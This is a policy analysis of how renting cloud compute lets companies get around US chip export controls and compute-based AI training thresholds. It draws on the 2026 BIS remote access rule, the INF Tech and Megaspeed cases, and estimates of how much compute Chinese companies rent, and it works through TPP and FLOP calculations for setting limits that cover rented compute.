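# Closing the cloud route around AI compute limits: executive action, treaties and voluntary commitments

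## Compute limits, rented chips and the gap between them

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Governments have based several rules for advanced AI on it because the most capable models need a great deal of compute, and regulators can measure it before anyone knows what a new model can do. Some of these rules restrict who may obtain advanced chips. Others impose safety duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute.

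Renting chips weakens limits on chip purchases and requirements to report large training runs. A company barred from buying the chips can often use them over the internet, in a data centre in another country, and a company that doesn't want to report a large training run can spread it over rented machines that no regulator monitors. In November 2026 the US government acted against the first practice with a regulation on remote access, which means using a chip over a network from another location.

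### What a company rents

To train a model, a computer processes very large amounts of text or images and slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model after each batch. It does this through additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it took, which engineers write as a power of ten. For example, 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

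AI chips are processors, many of them descended from graphics cards, that carry out huge numbers of these steps in parallel. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for illustration, would need about 317 years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need less than twelve days, though real runs take longer because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

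Few organisations want to own ten thousand chips, so cloud providers buy them, install them in data centres and rent them out. The customer, who can be on another continent, logs in, sends data and code, and downloads the result, which may be a finished model. The chips never leave the data centre. Villasenor (2011), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, described the cloud as access to shared and often physically dispersed computing resources, and already listed export control among the problems it would create.

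### Training thresholds and chip controls

A training threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in total FLOP, above which legal duties apply. It is meant to pick out the few models powerful enough to justify safety obligations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the EU's AI Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original figure of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce the risks, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).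 These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

The EU threshold is becoming outdated. The European Commission explains in a question-and-answer page that the threshold should capture models at or beyond the best so far, and estimates that such a training run costs an eight-figure sum. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

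The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

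New York's law uses the same number and nearly the same definitions as California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) traces the deliberate match with California to amendments that the governor negotiated with the legislature and signed in March 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, so New York's threshold does not yet bind anyone. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

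Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes US export controls on chips since October 2022 as an attempt to limit the compute that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier models, military and civilian. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. Nobody can know what a chip will train when it leaves the factory, so BIS measures how much computing the chip can do. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Many chips run roughly twice as fast on numbers half as long, so without multiplying by bit length, the same chip would have several scores.

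A data centre's capacity can be measured by its aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all its chips. A thousand of the chips just described have an aggregate TPP of 16 million. The remote access rule of November 2026 sets a limit of 12 million aggregate TPP on compute supplied to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

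A chip control is a licence requirement, and the government can grant licences generously or hardly at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A condition in the Federal Register text addresses renting by requiring the recipient to run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, so that unauthorised parties do not get remote access to the chips.

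### Why renting was not an export

US export controls on civilian technology apply when someone transfers something, such as by shipping a chip, transmitting software or handing over technical data. In January 2009, replying to a letter received the previous October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that a company selling computing capacity over a network does none of these things. The service fell outside the export regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of whatever results the customer took home.

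Even under the opinion, sending controlled software or non-public manuals to the customer would still be an export. A US provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that the service would do so. Treasury sanctions could apply separately.

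BIS also already had a rule that covered remote use. A licence exception called APP let companies ship certain computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which a job may run on many machines at once and nobody can tell which. That reasoning fits poorly with a present-day contract for several thousand identified AI chips.

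The second opinion addressed a different question from the first, though it is often cited as simply confirming it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with customers who use a software application on a US server without downloading it. Consistent with its 2009 view, BIS found no export of software, but it noted that technology might still be exported. It did not consider the rental of processors for AI training, which was hardly a concern in 2014. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes these opinions, and one from 2011 on foreign IT staff, as specific to their facts and never a complete set of rules for the cloud.

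The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) builds on them. Latham & Watkins explain that buyers in countries of concern could then no longer receive the chips, but could generally use them remotely in the United States or in any country to which exports needed no licence. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* reaches the same conclusion about the law before November 2026, and adds that the new rule restricts this remote use but still allows some of it.

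A Chinese company that rented controlled chips in a third country usually broke no US export rule. "Evasion" fairly describes the effect on policy, but prosecutors would have had little basis for a case.

### Evading a chip control and evading a threshold

Renting has quite different consequences for a training threshold.

| | Chip export control | Training threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator counts | Speed of the chips, in TPP | Total operations in training, in FLOP |
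| Who carries the duty | Whoever exports or transfers the chips | The developer of the model |
| Effect of renting | The customer gets the compute and no chip moves to it | The duty stays, but outsiders find the total harder to check |
| Remedy | Extend the control to chips that serve remote customers | Give the regulator a count that does not depend on the developer |

In California and New York, a frontier developer is the person who trained the model or started to train it, regardless of who owns the chips. A developer that rents all its chips has the same duties as it would with its own data centre. A cloud provider that only rents out machines is not a developer, so the threshold gives it no duties.

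Renting lets such a developer hide how much compute it has used. Suppose it trains one model in three stages at three providers, using 4 × 10^25 operations at each. The law counts all three stages, so the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the American threshold, but each provider has seen less than half of the limit and only the developer knows the total. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

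The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer that rents machines outside the state is still subject to the Act if it offers its model in New York, but might not be if it keeps the model for its own use outside the state.

The practical target of the chip control is the cloud provider, which holds American chips and wants more of them. The customer may be a company in Shenzhen that US officials cannot inspect or fine. The compute threshold still targets the developer, and the provider is useful mainly as a source of information about the developer's compute use. A government may serve both purposes by imposing KYC checks on cloud providers, but it needs to know customers' ownership and headquarters for the chip control and their accumulated use for the threshold.

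### Instruments and yardsticks

Governments can respond with executive action, treaties or voluntary commitments. In executive action, a president, ministry or agency uses powers it already has, as BIS did with the remote access rule. A legislature can widen those powers first. The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House passed in January 2026, would widen BIS's powers, but BIS would still have to write the controls.

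The second family is agreements between states, from binding treaties to looser monitoring arrangements. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite US resistance. The EU has also backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

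The third family is voluntary commitments, in which companies promise to do something that no law requires, such as screening customers. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

Five yardsticks serve to compare these instruments.

*Speed* is the time between a government's decision to act and the day a provider or customer must behave differently. BIS put the remote access rule on public display on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, though BIS gave data centres already serving the customers concerned 90 days. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the Act's duties begin about eighteen months later. The remote access rule also took eighteen months if the count starts in May 2025, when BIS promised to replace an earlier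 chip regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule.

*Legal durability* is the likelihood that an instrument still binds after a lawsuit, a change of government or a conflict with higher law. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, was not durable. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the rule and confirms that it was never enforced. Statutes are harder to undo, but Congress can override those passed by states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws for three years.

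*Political cost* is the opposition the government faces at home and abroad. The US government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and US partners, but the Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22. That margin probably overstates support for the policy, because the bill leaves open which chips and customers BIS would control, and companies would fight over those questions.

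*Effectiveness* is the share of the targeted compute that an instrument denies or causes to be counted, once customers have had time to adjust. A ban that only moves customers from one data centre to another scores close to zero, however many providers comply.

*Effects on cloud providers and allies* covers lost customers, compliance work, and strain on the countries that host the rented data centres. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pairs the new restrictions with a commitment to promote American technology worldwide, and a rule that drives foreign data centres to other suppliers would work against that commitment. Some of the burden comes from changing a settled rule. Wise and colleagues at the law firm Crowell & Moring point out that cloud companies have built their compliance operations for nearly twenty years on the understanding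 that selling computing power is not an export.

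## Working out how a limit is being evaded

A government that suspects evasion must first find out which route companies are using, because a remedy for one route may do nothing about another. A new law on renting would do little to stop smugglers, who already break the law, and customs inspections cannot stop a company that rents its chips openly. There are five main routes, and one company may use several.

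| Route | Is it lawful? | Who knows about it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad in the company's own name | Yes before 19 November 2026; large rentals may now need a US licence | The customer and the provider | Contracts, deposits, company filings, tender documents |
| Renting through a subsidiary or intermediary | Usually yes before that date; the ultimate parent's headquarters now matters | The customer and the intermediary, but not always the provider | Company registers, the source of payments |
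| Renting inside the United States | Yes, and the remote access rule does not cover it | The customer and the US provider | The provider's customer records |
| Dividing work among several providers | Yes in itself, but a training threshold still counts the total | Only the developer knows the total | Usage records from all the providers, added together |
| Presenting smuggled chips as a cloud business | No | The smugglers and the final user | Imports that exceed the chips on site; restricted chips found in China |

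The date of a rental therefore matters as much as its form. Data centres in South-East Asia could lawfully serve Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, until November 2026, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

Intermediaries can be ordinary businesses. 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* reports that Shenzhen University went through a company called Yunda Technology to spend about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account with A100 and H100 chips, which US rules barred from export to China. The sum is far too small to train a frontier model, but the same arrangement would work for a larger customer, and the provider would see only the intermediary's name unless it asked who was using the account.

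There is less evidence of divided training runs. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, warns that developers can spread a frontier training run over several clusters to hide its size, but gives no example of one that did. Until November 2026, US law did not limit how much compute Chinese developers could rent, so they had little reason to hide a run's size this way. The capacity limit in the remote access rule may now give them a reason.

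### Indonesia, Malaysia and Japan

The clearest case of lawful rental abroad involves INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the start-up was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in Indonesia. The US government does not allow the sale of these chips to China. According to Tom's Hardware, a company in Jakarta operated the chips, and lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal.

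According to PC Gamer, the Journal found that Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks of servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. That link worried US officials, but Aivres is an American company and could legally buy and resell Nvidia's products as long as it followed the export rules.

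PC Gamer also describes the chips as having made their way to China, although they were running in Jakarta. Such wording is common in coverage of these cases, and it obscures the chips' location, which determines whether anyone broke the law. A chip moved to China without a licence is contraband, but the Chinese company that used chips in Jakarta was using a service.

Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, used servers with Nvidia chips there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. If the account is right, monitoring internet traffic between China and Malaysia would have missed most of the work because the engineers carried the data by plane, but the rental contract would still have shown it.

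Larger companies rent more computing power. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries. Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, so a government that changes the rules will interfere with existing contracts.

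### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is harder to classify, because the evidence fits lawful rental, smuggling or a mixture of the two. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Indonesia and Malaysia, and Thairath names Alibaba as a key client. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, cites press figures showing that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, making it the largest importer in South-East Asia. Kondi also found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

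BIS officials inspected one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres in late 2024, and what they saw added to their suspicions, according to Tom's Hardware. A year later Bloomberg reported that the company had imported more chips than appeared to be running in its known data centres. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of that report, US investigators were asking whether Megaspeed had moved chips into China without a licence, and whether it was really a Chinese company despite its registration in Singapore. US controls also cover chips sold abroad to companies with headquarters in China, so there could have been a violation even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

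A gap between imports and working chips does not prove smuggling, since the missing chips could be in storage or in a data centre that reporters had not found. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and confirmed there was no evidence of violations. Nvidia said an investigation had "debunked" the claims. But China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) also notes that the Commerce Department later handed its investigation to the Justice Department, which suggests it did not consider the matter closed.

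More direct evidence appeared in November 2026, when Bloomberg described a network of Chinese companies smuggling Nvidia chips, with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, at its centre (Moon, 2026, *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*). Two weeks later, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had traced a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which had passed through the manufacturer Gigabyte Technology. A restricted rack inside China is much stronger evidence of diversion than a gap in import figures, but it does not establish how many others followed or whether they came from Megaspeed's stock. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found large imports after that.

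Reuters then obtained records of 110 contracts, worth $13.3 billion, that Megaspeed approved in 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, lists two large entries for Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power.

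Each entry works out at about $3.45 million a system. If the systems were similar, the deposit covered the full price of the machines, and Alibaba's subsidiary was in effect paying for the hardware it would rent. That would be unusual for a rental, and it matters legally because US rules since 2023 have tried to stop companies from acquiring restricted chips on behalf of Chinese buyers. However, Reuters found nothing in the records to show that hardware reached China, and the records do not name the final users or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely.

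The US government blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed on 23 November 2026 over concerns about possible diversion. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Blacklisting restricts a company's access to American technology because of a suspected risk, so it is not a finding of guilt.

Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed concerns corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. A conviction for lying to a supplier about a server's buyer or destination would not by itself prove that the server reached China. In an earlier Singapore case, prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud on 27 February 2025 over servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia and then to unknown destinations, according to The Star's *Malaysia data centre market shaken by Singapore's chip smuggling probe* (2025). The minister K. Shanmugam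 said the case was not directly tied to US export controls and had begun with an anonymous tip, Fortune (2025) reported.

Researchers have documented some physical diversion, but in much smaller amounts. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. Kondi counted only chips that trade data and government records explicitly mention, and thinks the true volume is almost certainly larger.

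### Kimi K3 and the review of August 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to the newest American models on benchmarks. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

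BIS set out to make one list of countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China, and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. Stanciuc calls the second list unusual because the remote use was legal, and enforcement teams don't usually list countries for legal activity. But keeping the lists separate was sensible, because smuggling calls for investigators and better customs checks, while remote use required the US government to decide whether to change its own rules.

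A model's capabilities are poor evidence of where its developer got the compute. Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on smuggled, rented or Chinese chips, or a mixture, and its benchmark scores would be the same. The release created political pressure to act before anyone had published evidence about how Moonshot got its compute.

The government's record was inconsistent too. The Commerce Department had shelved draft rules that included a curb on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and President Trump had approved exports to China of the H200, a chip that smugglers were also moving. It was also unclear whether BIS had the power to police cloud contracts. If existing law had plainly covered them, lawmakers would have had less reason to write the Remote Access Security Act, the subject of Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026).

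### Chips in American data centres

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips in the United States, either by renting them from American cloud companies or by having a subsidiary build its own data centre. Tan explains that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few tools to prevent it.

*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, that American data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. The centre attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from US providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may not serve a Chinese AI laboratory, since ByteDance still owns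 19.9% of TikTok's US business.

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese spending on compute in US data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the figure above. At the price Indosat paid for its racks, about $43,000 a chip, 60,000 chips would cost roughly $2.6 billion and 200,000 would cost less than $9 billion. SemiAnalysis may be counting buildings, electricity and years of future rent, or it may believe that Chinese companies rent much more compute.

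Chinese companies could well rent more compute in the United States. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centres, as the remote access rule does, would encourage them to turn to American ones. However, they have probably preferred third countries until now because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily within the United States.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

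Nobody has published a reliable count of how much cloud compute Chinese companies use. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, none would say. Researchers therefore estimate the amount from chip sales, press reports and tender documents. They usually express it in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5.

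In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimates China's remote compute at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria started with the data centres abroad that Chinese companies were known to use and gave each a range of possible sizes. The range was narrow for INF Tech, where reporters had a chip count, and wide for a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, the largest source of uncertainty. Zakaria then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from each range and adds up the results. The estimate is the median of those totals.

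Such a simulation shows how much uncertain inputs can change the total, but it can't correct a bad input. One of Zakaria's inputs is a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, which is necessarily a guess. New information can also change such estimates. When news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, Zakaria's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

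Rented chips are the largest of Zakaria's four sources, making up a little over a third of the total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The others are about 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips, 460,000 of legally imported chips and 452,000 of smuggled ones. If those three stay at their central estimates, rental's share would be about a quarter using its low figure and about half using its high figure.

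In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need, and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since Corvino describes this method as less precise and more dependent on guesswork. It also supports only the total, not the share that Chinese companies rent.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets wider bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is all the compute a customer could in principle rent. King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that serve American frontier laboratories leaves 11 million, and sorting through the remaining buyers reduces this to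 9 million. The lower bound is the sum of what journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

The highest estimate is thirteen times the lowest, but the preferred figures are much closer, at roughly 0.7 million and 1 million. The figures for American data centres are compatible with these. If ByteDance's 60,000 Blackwells were the whole of the 13% share, China's total remote access would be about 460,000 Blackwells, or 1.15 million H100-equivalents. However, all these researchers rely on many of the same news reports, so a large rental that no journalist found would be missing from every list.

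Smuggling may be nearly as large a route as rental. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is well above Zakaria's figure of 452,000, though the ranges overlap. Stopping all rental would still leave a substantial supply of illegal chips, and their price would probably rise as customers lost the lawful alternative.

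Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems mistaken, since the chips in a training run need fast connections to one another but the customer can be far away. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained leading models this way. Cluster size is a better reason for doubt. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt an existing frontier model but were far too few to train a new one, so a million chips in small groups would be less useful than the same number in large clusters.

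### The argument for tolerating rental

Some people regard rental as the safer outcome. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this view, but there are serious arguments for it. If a chip is in Malaysia, the US government can put pressure on the operator, and the operator can cut the customer off, whereas a chip smuggled into Shanghai cannot be recovered. Rented chips are also less suitable for some military purposes, such as autonomous weapons, which need local computing hardware.

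Tan adds that renting compute to Chinese developers could reveal what they are building. American cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from them about foreigners abroad. There is also a case for keeping the threat of a cut-off in reserve, because the US government can impose one suddenly only once. Doing it early would give China more reason to develop its own chips and give up leverage the US might need in a later crisis.

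The main reply is that although the chips stay where they are, a developer can download the model it trained on them, and cutting off its account afterwards does not take the model back. Huang conceded in the same hearing that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. If so, banning sales while permitting rentals gives up most of what the ban was meant to achieve. Tan also reports the objection that easy rental weakens the US government's bargaining position on chip licences, because China has less need of the chips it is asking to buy.

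Rental also gives the US government less of a view of Chinese AI development than is claimed. The view is best when the provider is American, but the Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that about 87% of the remote access is outside the United States. Some of that is in data centres run by American companies, but a company like Megaspeed has no general duty to tell the US government what its customers do. King knows of no provider that shares its total of Chinese rentals with the government. Without that information, officials can't learn much from the rentals or know which accounts to close in a crisis, so the argument for tolerating rental also supports requiring providers to identify and report their largest customers.

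## Setting a limit that covers rented compute

A rule about the largest cloud customers has to define "largest", which means choosing a unit of measurement, whose compute to add together and over what period. A customer can exploit a gap in any of these definitions, whatever threshold the rule sets.

### What to count

| Unit | Who can measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Anyone who can inspect the data centre | Treats fast and slow chips alike |
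| Capacity, in aggregate TPP | The provider, from its inventory and contracts | Ignores how long the customer keeps the chips |
| Chip-hours | The provider, from its billing records | Does not show how hard the chips worked |
| Total FLOP of a training run | The developer | Outsiders have to trust the developer or estimate |

Chips are the easiest thing to count, but a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. The AI Diffusion Rule relied mainly on total computing power for this reason, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The remote access rule also limits capacity.

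Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours rented, come closer to what a training threshold measures. A provider cannot directly see the total FLOP of a customer's training run, but it can calculate an upper limit from the chip-hours and the chips' top speed.

### What 12 million TPP can train

The remote access rule's limit of 12 million aggregate TPP can be converted into operations and then compared with the training thresholds in Europe and the United States.

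Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, dividing the limit by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,830. The limit therefore equals about 758 H100s, or roughly 300 of the newer B200s. The White House used nearly the same conversion in January 2025, when it equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP a chip.

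No training run keeps its chips at full speed. The share of the theoretical speed a run achieves is called its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. At that rate, 758 H100s perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second, which is 2.6 × 10^22 a day and 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days. They would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 10.6 years to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

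The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The last two columns give the number of separate sites, each exactly at the limit, that would together reach each threshold in 90 days.

| Numbers and utilisation | FLOP in 90 days at one site | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Sites for 10^25 | Sites for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17 months | 14.1 years | 6 | 58 |
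| 16-bit, 40% | 2.3 × 10^24 | 13 months | 10.6 years | 5 | 43 |
| 16-bit, 50% | 2.9 × 10^24 | 10 months | 8.5 years | 4 | 35 |
| 8-bit, 30% | 3.5 × 10^24 | 8 months | 7.0 years | 3 | 29 |
| 8-bit, 40% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3 | 22 |

An H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both. A customer that can train with 8-bit numbers therefore gets about twice as many operations from the same permitted capacity. The training thresholds don't depend on bit length, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers also reaches a reporting threshold in about half the time.

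One site at the limit is far too small to train a frontier model from scratch in a useful time. However, 43 such sites would together have about 32,600 H100s. If they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, which is a generous assumption, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in three months without any site exceeding the limit.

### Whose compute to add together

The remote access rule adds up the compute in a single data centre or across "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta would count as about 5,750 H100s, or more than seven times the limit. If the same chips were spread evenly over eight unconnected data centres, each centre would be under the limit.

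Dividing the chips in this way would make it much harder to train one large model, but it would barely hinder a company that wants to answer users' questions or run many small experiments, because those jobs hardly need to communicate with one another. A test based on links between sites is therefore better at restricting large training runs than at restricting total compute use.

Even so, a limit on each site could greatly reduce total use. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad. Spreading them out at 758 per site would take about 1,360 unconnected sites, which would be slow and expensive to arrange.

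That calculation assumes that all the restricted customers in a building share one limit. If each customer has its own, twenty customers could use more than 15,000 H100s between them in one building, and 68 such buildings would hold the whole million. Law firms' summaries of the remote access rule can be read either way. Morrison Foerster writes of compute supplied to "companies" with headquarters in the listed countries, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* writes of "an entity". A drafter can prevent the confusion with one sentence stating whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together.

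If the limit applies to each customer, it has to cover the whole corporate group. Otherwise a company could set up ten subsidiaries and get a separate allowance for each. There is a precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule, which barred some approved companies from placing more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside certain countries. According to CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the regulations, that total included chips belonging to every subsidiary and parent.

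That provision counted chips the group owned, but a cloud customer owns none of the chips it rents. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised in its guidance on the AI Diffusion Rule that one company may own the data centre, another may own the chips, and others may provide security or have access to the compute. A limit on rented compute should therefore count the compute a customer can access and attribute it to the customer's ultimate parent.

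A government can also limit the total chips in a whole country. The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), did this for many countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which a host government could double through arrangements with the United States. Chips for a company without special authorisation counted against the host country's quota, while a company with authorisation received its own quota.

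A national total prevents customers from escaping a limit by moving to a neighbouring data centre, but it makes local companies compete with foreign tenants for the same quota. It also does not replace a limit on each customer, because one customer with all 50,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months, assuming the same 40% utilisation.

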